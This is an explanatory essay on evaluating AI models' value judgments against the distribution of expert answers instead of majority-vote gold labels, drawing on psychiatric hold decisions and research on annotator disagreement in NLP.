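# Using the Spread of Expert Disagreement as the Reference for Evaluating AI Value Judgments

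## What does it mean to use expert disagreement as the reference?

Using expert disagreement as the reference means putting the same question to a group of experts and comparing an AI model with the whole spread of their answers, instead of with a single answer key. The method is used to evaluate how models handle value judgments. A value judgment is a decision that depends on how someone weighs competing goods, so people who agree on all the facts can still decide differently. Many of the examples come from medicine, where the issue is already practical. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that by early 2026 more than 40 million people a day used ChatGPT for health questions.

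In a psychiatric emergency, a doctor can either hold a patient in hospital against their will or discharge them. In Pennsylvania, a single emergency physician can impose a hold of up to five days on someone who seems dangerous to themselves or others because of mental illness (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025, *A Danger to Self and Others*). Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) include a hold-or-discharge case among the dilemmas they put to doctors and language models in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* They tag the hold as promoting the patient's good and avoiding harm, but violating autonomy and justice.

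Now suppose that 25 doctors read the case, and that 14 would hold the patient while 11 would discharge. (The count is invented, but splits of this size are common enough.)

### What a majority vote discards

The usual way to turn these 25 answers into a test item is to treat the majority answer, "hold", as the correct one, called the gold label. This method assumes that each item has one correct label and that disagreement among labellers is noise for aggregation to remove. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes this assumption as traditional in building labelled datasets.

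The assumption gives odd results in the psychiatric case. A model that recommends discharge scores zero, just as it would if all 25 doctors had chosen the hold. The 11 doctors who disagreed with the majority would also score zero. If two of the 14 doctors who chose the hold changed their minds, the gold label would become "discharge" and every model's score on the item would flip, although medical opinion had barely changed. Majority voting also removes a group's view from item after item if the minority answers come mostly from that group. This is the main criticism in *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review that focuses especially on ratings of toxic and unsafe text.

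The alternative is to keep all the answers. The 25 doctors form a panel, and their answer distribution on this case is 56% hold and 44% discharge. Machine learning researchers also call this distribution a soft label. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) mentions a second option, disaggregated labels, which preserve each person's answer. An evaluator can study one case using only the shares, but needs the individual records to follow the same doctor across cases.

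Entropy condenses an answer distribution into one number for how evenly the answers split. With two options, and a share $p$ of the panel choosing one of them, it is

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is 0 when everybody agrees and 1 at an even split. For the 14–11 vote, $p$ is 0.56 and the entropy is about 0.99, almost the same as for an even split. A 24–1 vote has an entropy of about 0.24, though both votes produce the same gold label. But entropy ignores direction, so an 11–14 vote would also score about 0.99. A model's answers can have the same entropy as the doctors' votes while favoring the opposite answer.

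Inter-annotator agreement starts from pairs of people. Twenty-five doctors make 300 pairs, and on the 14–11 vote 146 of those pairs agree, or 49%. On the 24–1 vote 92% do. But raw percentages flatter the raters, because people also agree by luck. Two doctors who each discharge nine patients in ten would agree about 82% of patients if they never examined anyone and simply drew lots at those rates. Chance-corrected coefficients such as Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, which evaluators compute over a whole set of cases, allow for this. Kappa takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that was available:

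$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Borgohain and Mariathas had three AI models sort grading criteria into factual, procedural and normative ones. The models agreed 80% of the time, and chance alone would have produced 65% agreement. Kappa was therefore 0.15 divided by 0.35, or about 0.43, which counts as moderate agreement.

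Low coefficients are normal where people label subjective material. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) cites 0.27 for a well-known collection of texts labelled by emotion and 0.46 for one labelled for hate speech. But a low kappa does not necessarily mean that values are at stake. In field trials of the American diagnostic manual DSM-5, which Borgohain and Mariathas also cite, the kappa for major depression was 0.28, almost the same as for the emotion labels, even though diagnosing depression is not mainly a matter of deciding which goods to favour.

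### Value judgments and hard factual questions

So the size of a disagreement does not show what kind it is. Pathologists reading breast biopsies reach only about 75% concordance, and only 48% on borderline cases of atypia (abnormal-looking cells), which is roughly the level of the 14–11 vote. But the pathologists disagree about the state of the tissue, so a better test might settle the question and show that some of them were wrong.

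A thought experiment can separate factual disagreement from disagreement about values. If every doctor on the panel had the same reliable forecast of what would happen to the patient under each option, any disagreement that disappeared would have been factual. Doctors who still disagreed about whether to hold or discharge the patient would be weighing safety and liberty differently, and more data about the patient would not resolve their disagreement.

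The distinction determines whether the spread is a sensible reference. If 14 of 25 doctors believe that two drugs interact dangerously and 11 believe they don't, a model should find out whether the drugs interact rather than answer "yes" 56% of the time. The physicians who reviewed candidate cases for Chandak and colleagues therefore rejected those that depended mainly on clinical evidence.

Real questions usually involve a mixture, as involuntary hospitalization shows. Lavie, Lee and Jacobson (2026), in *Identifying psychiatrist characteristics associated with likelihood of recommending involuntary hospitalization for patients*, gave 246 American psychiatrists and trainees short emergency cases and asked whether they would admit or discharge each patient. All of them agreed on the case designed as a clear admission, and all but one agreed on the clear discharge. On five harder cases, the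 average respondent admitted 48% of the patients, but some admitted none and others admitted all five. Because the respondents were nearly unanimous on the easy cases, it is hard to dismiss their spread on the harder ones as carelessness or ignorance.

A greater willingness to admit went along with paternalism, which is a value about, roughly, how far a doctor should override a patient's wishes for the patient's benefit. It also went along with the belief that involuntary hospitalization helps patients, which is a claim about the world. A Swedish interview study of compulsory care for borderline personality disorder, summarised in the scoping review *Ethical Issues in Clinical Decision-Making about Involuntary Psychiatric Treatment*, points more firmly to values. It found that practice depended on the individual psychiatrist's judgments and values, not on clinical or legal guidelines. But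 "personal judgments" could include beliefs about what works.

And the factual belief may be wrong. Emanuel and colleagues studied evaluations in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where patients are assigned to physicians almost at random and some physicians hospitalize much more readily than others. They could therefore estimate how hospitalization affects "judgment call" patients, whom some physicians would hold and others would release. Within three months, hospitalization raised the probability of death by suicide or overdose by 1.0 percentage point, from a base of 1.1%, and the probability of a violent-crime charge by 2.6 points, from a base of 3.3%.

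These are preliminary results from one county, and an average over such patients may not hold for the one in front of the doctor. Still, they bear on the 14–11 vote. The dilemma was supposed to be between the patient's safety and liberty. If a hold makes patients of this type less safe, discharge is better on both counts, and there is much less to weigh. Some of the 14 doctors would then be making a factual mistake that looks like a difference in values.

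Some disagreement also comes from ordinary slips. A doctor may misread the case, or may be strict across the board out of habit. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a statistical treatment of human labelling, replaces the single true label with the answer each annotator believes correct, but it keeps the error terms. Even when doctors can legitimately differ, some of their votes may not reflect their considered judgment.

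### Three ways to compare a model with a panel

An evaluator who has a panel's answers to a real value judgment can compare them with at least three things, and these can differ from one another more easily than one might expect.

The most direct method compares the model's distribution of answers on one case with the panel's. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the evaluator can ask the same question many times and count the answers. A model that recommends the hold in 56 runs out of 100 matches the doctors' split exactly, while one that recommends it in all 100 is off by 44 percentage points. Several formulas can measure this distance, and they differ mainly when there are more than two options.

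A more lenient comparison checks whether the model's answer is among those that experts defend. On the 14–11 case, both "hold" and "discharge" pass. Someone has to decide how much expert support an answer needs to count, and that decision is open to dispute. On the 24–1 case, the lone dissenter's choice passes if one expert is enough but fails if the rule requires a tenth of the panel.

In the remaining comparison, the evaluator measures how far the model's whole pattern of choices, over perhaps 50 cases, lies from the panel's. To judge whether that distance is large, the evaluator also measures how far each doctor's pattern lies from the rest of the panel's. The doctors' distances form the expert range. If the model is no further from the panel than most of the doctors are, its pattern is one that a member of the panel might have had.

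A model that answers "hold" every time badly fails to match the panel's shares, but its answer is in the defended set. It may also fall within the expert range, because a doctor who answers a case once gives only one answer too. Each doctor's own distribution is 100–0 or 0–100, so each doctor would also fail to match the panel's shares. Most of the models that Chandak and colleagues tested gave nearly the same answer on every repetition, including on cases that divided the doctors, yet their overall priorities were within the doctors' range.

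Suppose a model chooses the more protective option in all 50 cases in a set, and the panel is divided on each case. Some doctors agree with each of the model's answers. But if no doctor on the panel chose the protective option more than 35 times, the model's overall pattern may well lie outside the expert range, and checking the answers one at a time would not reveal this. Whether a pattern is extreme depends on the panel and the number of cases. For example, a model that admitted all five of the difficult patients in the survey by Lavie and colleagues would have matched at least one of the doctors surveyed.

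A model can also match the overall pattern of doctors' answers but fail on an individual case. It might resemble a typical doctor on 49 cases and recommend something on the fiftieth that all 25 doctors reject. That answer would barely change an average over 50 cases, but it is the only one that matters to the patient in that case. The individual recommendations therefore need to be checked even when the overall pattern looks good.

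### Three kinds of pluralism

These comparisons concern measurement, which is a separate question from what a model should do when people disagree. Most writers on the second question now use terms from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which defines three ways a model can be pluralistic.

Distributional pluralism means that the model gives each answer as often as a chosen reference population does. In the psychiatric case, it would recommend the hold to about 56 of every 100 people who asked.

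Overton pluralism means that the model's response includes all the reasonable answers. To count as reasonable, an answer needs suggestive but inconclusive evidence or the agreement of a significant part of the population. Here the model would present both the hold and the discharge, presumably with the reasons for each.

Steerable pluralism means the model can answer faithfully from a perspective someone specifies. If a user told it to put the patient's liberty first, it would recommend whatever follows from that priority, probably discharge.

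The three kinds of pluralism only partly match the comparisons. Comparing shares directly tests distributional pluralism. Checking an answer against the defended set is a weaker requirement than Overton pluralism, because one defensible answer is enough to pass, while an Overton-pluralistic response has to cover all of them. None of the three kinds corresponds to the expert range. Steerable pluralism needs a different test, in which the evaluator changes the instructions and checks whether the answers change to match.

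In their survey of this literature, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) insist that evaluators also specify whose answers define success. In their hypothetical example, 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size choose option A. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second matches the combined population's 50–50 split exactly, but is off by 60 percentage points for each group. Combining psychiatrists who work on inpatient wards with those who don't in one panel could hide a similar error, since Lavie and colleagues found that the ward psychiatrists were more inclined to admit patients.

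## Where did the idea come from?

The practice of keeping every answer comes from natural language processing, the branch of computer science concerned with text. Most of the questions there were much less serious than whether to hold a patient. Researchers paid people to label sentences, trained programs on the labels, and scored the programs against more labels of the same kind. When the labellers disagreed, the researchers had to decide how to handle the disagreement.

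For a long time, researchers handled disagreement among labellers by trying to recover a single correct label. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, identifies a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 as the foundation of this approach. The method jointly estimates a hidden correct label for each item and an error rate for each labeller. Unlike a majority vote, it can give a reliable labeller more weight than a careless one. But when two careful people read the same item differently, it has to treat at least one of them as mistaken.

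### CrowdTruth and the seven myths

*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) was an early, blunt attack on this way of thinking. Its evidence came from medical text. Annotators chose which relation, such as *treats*, *causes* or *side effect*, a sentence expressed between two highlighted terms. One sentence linked gadolinium agents, contrast dyes used in scans, to a fibrosis in patients with kidney failure. Some annotators chose *cause* and others *side effect*. By definition, a cause is enough to produce its effect, while a side effect only might occur, but most experts could not tell from the sentence which one it expressed.

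Aroyo and Welty described seven assumptions behind ordinary annotation as myths: every item has one correct interpretation, disagreement is bad, more detailed guidelines help, one annotator per item is enough, experts annotate better, all items deserve equal weight, and labels never go out of date.

They object that guidelines can raise agreement without improving the labels. The guidelines for one older dataset told annotators to assume that geographic relations are static. Under that rule, a sentence about Monica Lewinsky going somewhere to get away from the capital counts as placing her in the capital. Annotators who follow the rule will agree with one another, and a reader who thinks she has left will be wrong only because of the rule.

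Their alternative, CrowdTruth, gives the same sentence to many workers and counts how many choose each relation. If $n_r$ workers choose relation $r$, its score is

$$\text{score}(r) = \frac{n_r}{\sqrt{\sum_k n_k^2}}$$

A relation that everybody chooses scores 1. On the 14–11 vote about the psychiatric patient, "hold" would score 0.79 and "discharge" 0.62. These scores don't add up to 1, so they aren't shares of the vote, although Aroyo and Welty read each one as the probability that the sentence expresses the relation. They also gave clear sentences more weight than confusing ones, in both training and testing, reasoning that a program should be penalized less for failing where people are confused. That rule would be backwards for value judgments, because the test is run for the cases that divide the doctors.

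In one experiment, the overall pattern of answers looked similar with 20 or 30 workers per sentence, but different with 10. In further experiments, the pattern settled at about 15 workers, though Aroyo and Welty expected the number to vary with the subject.

CrowdTruth treated only some disagreement as meaningful. It marks a worker as low quality if they consistently disagree with the crowd and don't generally agree with any other worker either. On a crowdsourcing site, this catches people who click at random, and Aroyo and Welty report that their worker measures were more than 90% effective. On a panel of 25 doctors, the same rule could exclude the only doctor who puts great weight on a patient's liberty.

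Aroyo and Welty's criticism of experts needs careful treatment because the later use of expert panels seems to contradict it. They compared medical experts with groups of 30 crowd workers. The experts agreed on only 30% of the sentences, and the crowd's most popular answer matched theirs in 95% of those cases. Across all the relations, crowd accuracy was 0.81 and expert accuracy was 0.79. The experts typically erred by relying on what they already knew instead of what the sentence said. For example, when a sentence merely mentioned that a physician had identified the relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease, they marked *causes* because they knew the causal relation was true.

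But the task was to judge what a sentence expresses, which any fluent reader can do. Whether to hold a patient depends partly on what tends to happen to such patients, and medical knowledge helps with that. So the result is a reason to avoid asking experts questions that don't need their expertise, but a weak argument against asking them about medicine.

Aroyo and Welty also concluded that "outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative". Their method doesn't depend on this claim, and their experiments support only a much narrower one, that some sentences have no single correct relation.

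### Testing whether the disagreement is noise

The disagreement might still average out with enough labels. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019) on natural language inference, a task in which a person reads one sentence and judges whether a second is true given the first.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 100 sentence pairs from each of five existing datasets and showed every pair to 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person moved a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true". After removing unreliable workers and pairs with too few usable answers, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 answers each. They rescaled the answers because some people use the ends of a slider much more than others.

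If disagreement is noise around one true answer, the answers to a pair should form a single hump, which may be wide if the pair is difficult. If people read the pair in different ways, there may be two humps. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set ten answers aside and fitted two statistical models to the rest. One was a single bell curve, and the other was a mixture that could use as many bell curves as it needed to fit the data. They checked which model gave the ten unseen answers the higher probability. A second hump that arose by chance in the fitted answers should not help predict the unseen ones.

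The single curve was good enough for most pairs, but for 20% of them the mixture gave a second curve more than a fifth of the weight. Where the two models differed, the mixture usually predicted the unseen answers better. For one of the divided pairs, the answer depended on whether swatting something means hitting it forcefully. More labels would probably only measure that division more precisely.

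Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether people disagreed because isolated sentences give too little context, and found that adding context increased disagreement. They made a new set of items and showed each at three levels of context: two words, two sentences, or a full paragraph followed by a sentence. The variance of the ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. For example, people broadly agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking, but disagreed more after reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal.

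Longer texts are also more tiring to read, which could raise the variance even if readers interpret them the same way. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call this part of the work exploratory. Fatigue is a weaker explanation for their other measure, the advantage of the mixture over the single curve, because random inattention should widen a peak rather than split it. That advantage was 0.11 for words, 0.21 for sentences and 0.22 for paragraphs. The safest reading is that extra context did not resolve the disagreement.

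They also tested whether language models pick up the human spread without special training. These models give a probability for each label, so a model that matched people would give 60–40 probabilities where people split 60–40. BERT, then among the best models, did not do this. Even on pairs where its top label matched the majority's, its probabilities missed the human distribution by 0.37, on a measure where chance variation in sampling alone would have produced 0.03.

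### A hundred answers per item

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, has 100 answers for each of 4,645 items. In the two parts taken from the SNLI and MNLI collections, people choose among "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" and "neither". In the third, αNLI, they read the beginning and end of a short story and choose which of two events better explains how the beginning led to the end.

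To reduce careless answers, Nie and colleagues screened annotators with items that nearly everyone answers the same way. Annotators had to get five of these right to start, then saw more in a training phase and others hidden among the real items. About 40% failed the entry test for SNLI and MNLI.

To find out how close a model could reasonably get to the 100 answers, Nie and colleagues asked entirely different people for another 100 answers for each of 200 items from each part. The distance between the two groups' answers is a human baseline. The table gives Jensen–Shannon distances, where 0 means identical distributions.

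| Part of ChaosNLI | Items | Majority label changed | Distance: equal odds for every label | Distance: closest model | Distance: second group of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| αNLI | 1,532 | 10.6% | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| SNLI | 1,514 | 25.0% | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| MNLI | 1,599 | 31.8% | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

The original gold labels came from five people for SNLI and MNLI, and from one for αNLI. In one SNLI item, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the question is whether she is listening to music. Three of the five original labellers said she definitely was. Of the 100 new labellers, 93 chose "neither".

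The rates of change for SNLI and MNLI are high partly because Nie and colleagues deliberately chose items on which only three of the original five labellers had agreed. The changed labels make up 3.8% of the full SNLI test collection and 5.1% of the MNLI one. Majority labels are therefore mostly dependable, but they are least dependable on the divided items, which are the ones that matter here.

None of the nine models came close to the human baseline, and on MNLI none did better than giving every label equal odds. On MNLI, the large versions of three models were all more accurate than the small versions, but all were further from the distribution of human labels. Accuracy against the majority label fell from about 90% on the items with the most agreement to about 50% on those with the least. These models are long out of date, but when people are almost evenly split, scoring against the majority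 label still mostly rewards a model for guessing which side has a few more votes.

### Keeping track of who gave which answer

Both inference studies pool the answers to each item without regard to who gave them. This is less satisfactory for hate speech. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) cites work in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowd workers about what counts as hate speech. It also cites a study of gang-related tweets in which people from the communities discussed drew on their own experience and labelled the tweets differently from graduate students. Few such people work on crowdsourcing sites, so a majority vote would usually go against them, although they may well understand the tweets best.

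Majority voting can also make the labels inconsistent. Suppose two posts contain the same insulting phrase and different small groups label them. If most of one group finds the phrase offensive and most of the other does not, a program will be trained on gold labels that contradict each other, even if each annotator judged consistently.

Davani and colleagues tried to avoid this by training one model to predict each annotator's labels separately. The predictions share most of the network, but each annotator has a small output layer. On 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, labelled by 18 people, they took the majority vote of the predicted labels and compared it with the real majority label. The model scored 59.5 on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and misses, against 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels in the usual way, so training on individual labels slightly improved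 predictions even of the majority label.

On labels for six emotions, the new model beat the usual one on only two, and on four once Davani and colleagues dropped the annotators who had given few labels. The two models' scores largely overlapped throughout. The new model was more consistently better at recognising contested items. The disagreement among its predictions for different annotators was generally a better guide to the real disagreement than the usual measures of a model's uncertainty.

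None of this separates a person's settled opinion from a slip. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, addressed that by asking what each annotator would answer most often if they could label the same item many times without remembering. They call this the annotator's primary label. To estimate it, they use items that the same person has labelled twice. If $p$ is the chance that any one answer departs from the primary label, then on a yes-or-no question a person contradicts themselves with probability

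$$r = 2p(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}$$

They estimate $r$ from groups of items with similar levels of disagreement, because few datasets repeat every question. They then remove the expected slips from the observed split. If a share $q$ of people gave an answer, the corrected share is $(q-p)/(1-2p)$. They set negative values to zero and rescale the shares to add up to one.

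Suppose doctors asked twice about a case like the psychiatric one changed their answer 18% of the time. Then $p$ is 0.1, and the 56–44 split becomes 57.5–42.5. Hardly anything happens, because slips in the two directions nearly cancel. Applied to the 24–1 vote, the same correction removes the dissenter altogether, since one stray answer in 25 is fewer than slips alone would lead one to expect. That is sensible on average, and unfair to a dissenter who meant it. (A rate estimated from cases like the 24–1 one would probably be lower, which might save them.)

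Gordon and colleagues then use the corrected split to score a classifier against each person's primary label instead of one gold label. Their main example is a popular test of detecting toxic comments, where models reportedly reached 0.95 on ROC AUC, a measure of how reliably a classifier ranks toxic comments above harmless ones (0.5 is chance). After the correction, the highest possible score was 0.73, which is what a hypothetical classifier would get if it always predicted the majority answer. That score is low because many people disagree with the majority. The correction changed little on ordinary image recognition.

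Gordon and colleagues did not think matching the distribution was the solution either. A platform must remove a comment or leave it up, so even a model that reproduces the 56–44 split perfectly still makes a decision that many people reject. The same is true when a hospital must decide who gets a bed.

Their 2022 follow-up, jury learning, is designed on the assumption that some people will be outvoted, and it makes the choice of who decides explicit. As Xu and Jurgens describe it, the system predicts each person's vote from information about the text, the annotator and the annotator's demographic group, and the developer chooses the jury whose predicted votes decide the outcome. A hospital could in principle ask for equal numbers of ward psychiatrists and others, so that neither group would prevail just because it made up most of the original panel. But the jurors' votes are predictions,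 and Xu and Jurgens warn that models which rely on coarse demographic categories, or on very few people from a group, may reproduce stereotypes of the group instead of its views.

### Perspectivism and its critics

By the early 2020s there was enough of this work that researchers needed a common term. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, proposed "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators and reserved "error" for mistakes such as slips of attention. She avoided "disagreement" because it suggests that the views cannot all hold. Her reasoning fits two readings of an ambiguous sentence better than it fits the psychiatric case, where both choices may be defensible but the doctor can only make one.

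Plank also noticed that most papers introducing methods for learning from varied labels still evaluated those methods against a single gold label. She urged researchers to change how they evaluated models as well as how they trained them, and to release each annotator's answers, with background information about the annotators where they could do so responsibly.

Perspectivism is the broader position that researchers should preserve individual human judgments in data, training and evaluation. Valerio Basile and others argued in 2021 that evaluation must account for disagreement, and Xu and Jurgens credit Federico Cabitza, Andrea Campagner and Basile with formalising the programme in 2023. In the weak form of perspectivism, researchers collect several judgments on each item but may still merge them into one label before training. In the strong form, they keep the judgments separate throughout.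 Comparing a language model with the spread of a panel's judgments requires the strong form only in evaluation, regardless of how the model was trained.

Valette's 2024 criticism, as Xu and Jurgens report it, is that poor working conditions make annotators less consistent, and that fine-grained labelling schemes can then inflate the disagreement. A perspectivist might therefore preserve disagreement that only reflects fatigue. This worry is plausible. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski paid 30 cents for a set of 20 judgments, and the median time per item in ChaosNLI was between 10 and 13 seconds. Xu and Jurgens also cite a study of four language tasks in which annotators were inconsistent with themselves about a quarter of the time.

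One reply is that fatigue should not produce the results of the inference studies, in which second clusters reappeared among unseen answers and two separate groups of 100 people gave nearly the same distribution. This answers the worry about random slips, but not the worry about bad task design. A confusing instruction may mislead the same proportion of people every time, so a misunderstanding can also produce a reproducible distribution.

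A better reply is that going back to gold labels would not help. If tired or confused people gave the answers, a majority vote merges their mistakes into the label and hides who made them. Finding the inconsistent annotators takes individual records and repeated questions, which perspectivists want to keep anyway. Valette's point is a better reason to pay annotators properly, give them time and check their consistency than to stop recording their differences, for which it is a weak reason. Xu and Jurgens accept much of the criticism. They say researchers across the literature often treat disagreement as a property of a dataset, when it partly results from how they ran the annotation, and they count this as a limitation of the whole literature.

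Xu and Jurgens's survey describes a field that has moved from estimating one hidden truth to predicting individual annotators, then groups, and recently, in only a few works, whole distributions. The most successful methods keep annotators distinct while letting the model learn from what they have in common. Xu and Jurgens find much less work on disagreement that comes from the text itself or from the wording of the task. They also find that most work on fairness reports gaps between groups without specifying what a fair result would be.

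The Learning with Disagreements shared tasks have given researchers a common setting for evaluating such systems. A recent example of the approach is *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026), which studies how to detect arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. Five people labelled each of 1,482 tweets. Every model that Pastor and Oostdijk fine-tuned plateaued at an F1 of about 0.67 against the majority labels, whatever data or features they added. A model that predicts the distribution of the five votes did no worse on F1 and captured the disagreement better.

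Gold labels are still widely used. *The Consensus Trap* (Kapania, Posada and colleagues, 2026), a review of research from seven leading venues between 2020 and 2025, describes the prevailing "ground truth" approach as based on treating disagreement as technical noise.

### From crowds of readers to panels of experts

Research moved fairly gradually from disagreement about sentences to disagreement about psychiatric holds. Work on hate speech had already brought values into annotation, since people who understand a post equally well can still differ over what is acceptable. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that annotators' moral values influence their judgments of offensiveness more than geography or culture does. Earlier studies had also found disagreement among experts. Aroyo and Welty's medical annotators disagreed on most sentences, and Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which the expert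 moderators of a large Reddit forum disagreed on 29% of removed posts, with a kappa of 0.46.

The larger change was that models went from labeling text people had written, as BERT and similar models did, to answering questions themselves, including questions about what someone ought to do. Researchers could then compare the human answers with a model's own advice. The 2024 roadmap by Sorensen and colleagues extended distribution matching to language models in general, and by 2026 Chandak and colleagues were comparing models with doctors on ethical dilemmas.

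One part of the justification is weaker for medical decisions than for language. In natural language inference, the working definition of a valid inference is roughly what a typical human reader would conclude. If readers split 60–40 over a sentence, that split is very nearly what the researchers want to measure, so there is little for the readers to be wrong about. The right medical decision is not defined by what a typical doctor would choose, so the hold may be wrong for the patient even if 14 of 25 doctors favour it. The language experiments show that disagreement can be stable and informative, and that a majority vote represents it badly. But they give no reason to think that the spread of expert opinion determines what is right to the extent that readers' judgments determine what a sentence conveys.

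## Why do experts disagree, and how much of it is error?

The spread of a panel's answers is a fair reference only if most of those answers were carefully considered. Suppose several of the 11 doctors who would discharge the psychiatric patient overlooked a sentence about a recent suicide attempt. A model that reproduced the 56–44 split would then be copying a reading mistake. An evaluator can't detect this from the votes alone, and needs another way to find out why the doctors disagreed.

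Researchers have proposed many lists of the causes of disagreement. According to Xu and Jurgens, Sandri and colleagues (2023) list sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), which deals with disagreement over legal cases, maps several such lists onto one another. The lists' broad categories overlap a good deal, while the finer ones mostly depend on the task. For value judgments, it helps to divide "subjectivity" into differences in factual beliefs and differences in values.

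| Source of disagreement | How it might arise in the psychiatric case | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A doctor overlooks the suicide attempt | Letting the doctor check the answer |
| Ambiguous wording | Some doctors take "hold" to mean one night, others five days | Rewriting the question |
| Missing information | The case omits whether the patient lives alone, and doctors assume different things | Adding the detail |
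| Different factual beliefs | Doctors disagree about whether a hold lowers the risk of suicide | Better evidence |
| Different values | Doctors expect the same outcomes but weigh liberty differently | No further fact about the patient |

Only the last row clearly describes disagreement that an evaluator wants to preserve. It may also make sense to keep differences in factual belief where the evidence is unsettled, although those answers will go out of date when the evidence improves.

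Disagreement caused by unclear wording or missing information can easily be mistaken for a difference of outlook. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "Berlin decided". Annotators will disagree about whether to label Berlin as a place or an organisation unless the guidelines cover city names that refer to governments. Similarly, whether a text with a reclaimed slur counts as hate speech depends on who wrote it, which may not be clear from the text.

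Sometimes people give different answers without disagreeing. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, annotators reviewed and classified their differences. Depending on the question, they had chosen the same answer for between 34% and 82% of comments. After they corrected errors and counted equally correct answers as agreement, the figure was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining differences came from reading a comment differently, and the annotators still recognised the other reading as valid. Compatible answers matter less in the psychiatric case, since a doctor can't both hold and discharge a patient. They would matter more if doctors wrote free-text advice, where one might suggest calling the family and another reviewing the medication, and neither would object to the other's suggestion.

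### Asking for opinions or imposing a rule

An evaluator can rule out some of these explanations before collecting any answers. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, which invites people to apply their own views, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply one view set out in the guidelines. A researcher who wants to know what people find hateful needs descriptive annotation, while a social media company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive annotation.

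In the psychiatric case, "Would you hold this patient?" is a descriptive question, while "Does this patient meet the legal criteria for an involuntary hold?", asked with the criteria attached, is a prescriptive one. If 14 doctors answer yes to the legal question and 11 answer no, either some of them have misapplied the criteria or the criteria are unclear, and someone should find out which. If the doctors split the same way over what they would do themselves, the disagreement may not need correcting.

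Röttger and colleagues tested how much the instructions matter. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts. The descriptive group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The prescriptive group received detailed guidelines and said whether a post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group but received only a short definition.

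| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Prescriptive question, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The groups saw the same posts and people were assigned to them at random, so the instructions almost certainly caused the difference. The guidelines probably changed which question people were answering, rather than their opinions about hate speech. The control group is the most useful part of the experiment for anyone building a test, because its members disagreed about as much as the descriptive group did, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts divided them. People who are told that criteria exist but aren't given them in detail seem to fall back on their own views. An evaluator who supplies a one-line definition of "appropriate care" will therefore mostly collect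 personal opinions, even if the question was meant to impose a standard.

Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that under the descriptive approach, which specifies no correct answer, a difference between answers may reflect a belief or a mistake. To tell which, the evaluator has to go back to the people who answered.

### Asking people to check their answers

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this for natural language inference in *VariErr NLI*. They gave four trained annotators 500 items from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI. Each annotator chose one or more labels ("true", "false" or "neither") for each item and wrote a sentence explaining each choice. This produced 1,933 labels, each with an explanation.

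At least a month later, the same four people saw all the pairs, including their own, without names and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if none of the people who gave it still accepts their own explanation for it. An unusual label is therefore not an error if the person who gave it still accepts their explanation, even if nobody else does.

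In one item, the premise is that newspapers might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece for preprints because marginal costs are very low. The annotators had to judge the statement that preprints can cost as much as five dollars. Annotators 1 and 3 chose "neither" because the premise gives how low the price might be but not how high. Annotator 2 chose "false" because the premise gives the price in cents, not dollars. Annotator 4 chose "true", and mostly just repeated the price as an explanation.

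In the second round, all four annotators accepted both explanations for "neither" and rejected the one for "true", including the person who had written it. Annotators 1 and 2 rejected the explanation for "false", which annotator 2 had written, but annotators 3 and 4 thought it made sense. If each label is judged by the person who gave it, "true" and "false" are both errors. If the other three annotators had decided by majority, "false" would have counted as valid.

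Of the two withdrawn labels, "true" looks like a slip, but two other trained people found "false" reasonable. The person who chose "false" may have withdrawn it because the case for "neither" was persuasive. Similarly, a doctor who voted to hold the psychiatric patient might reconsider after reading a colleague's reasons, even if the original vote wasn't careless.

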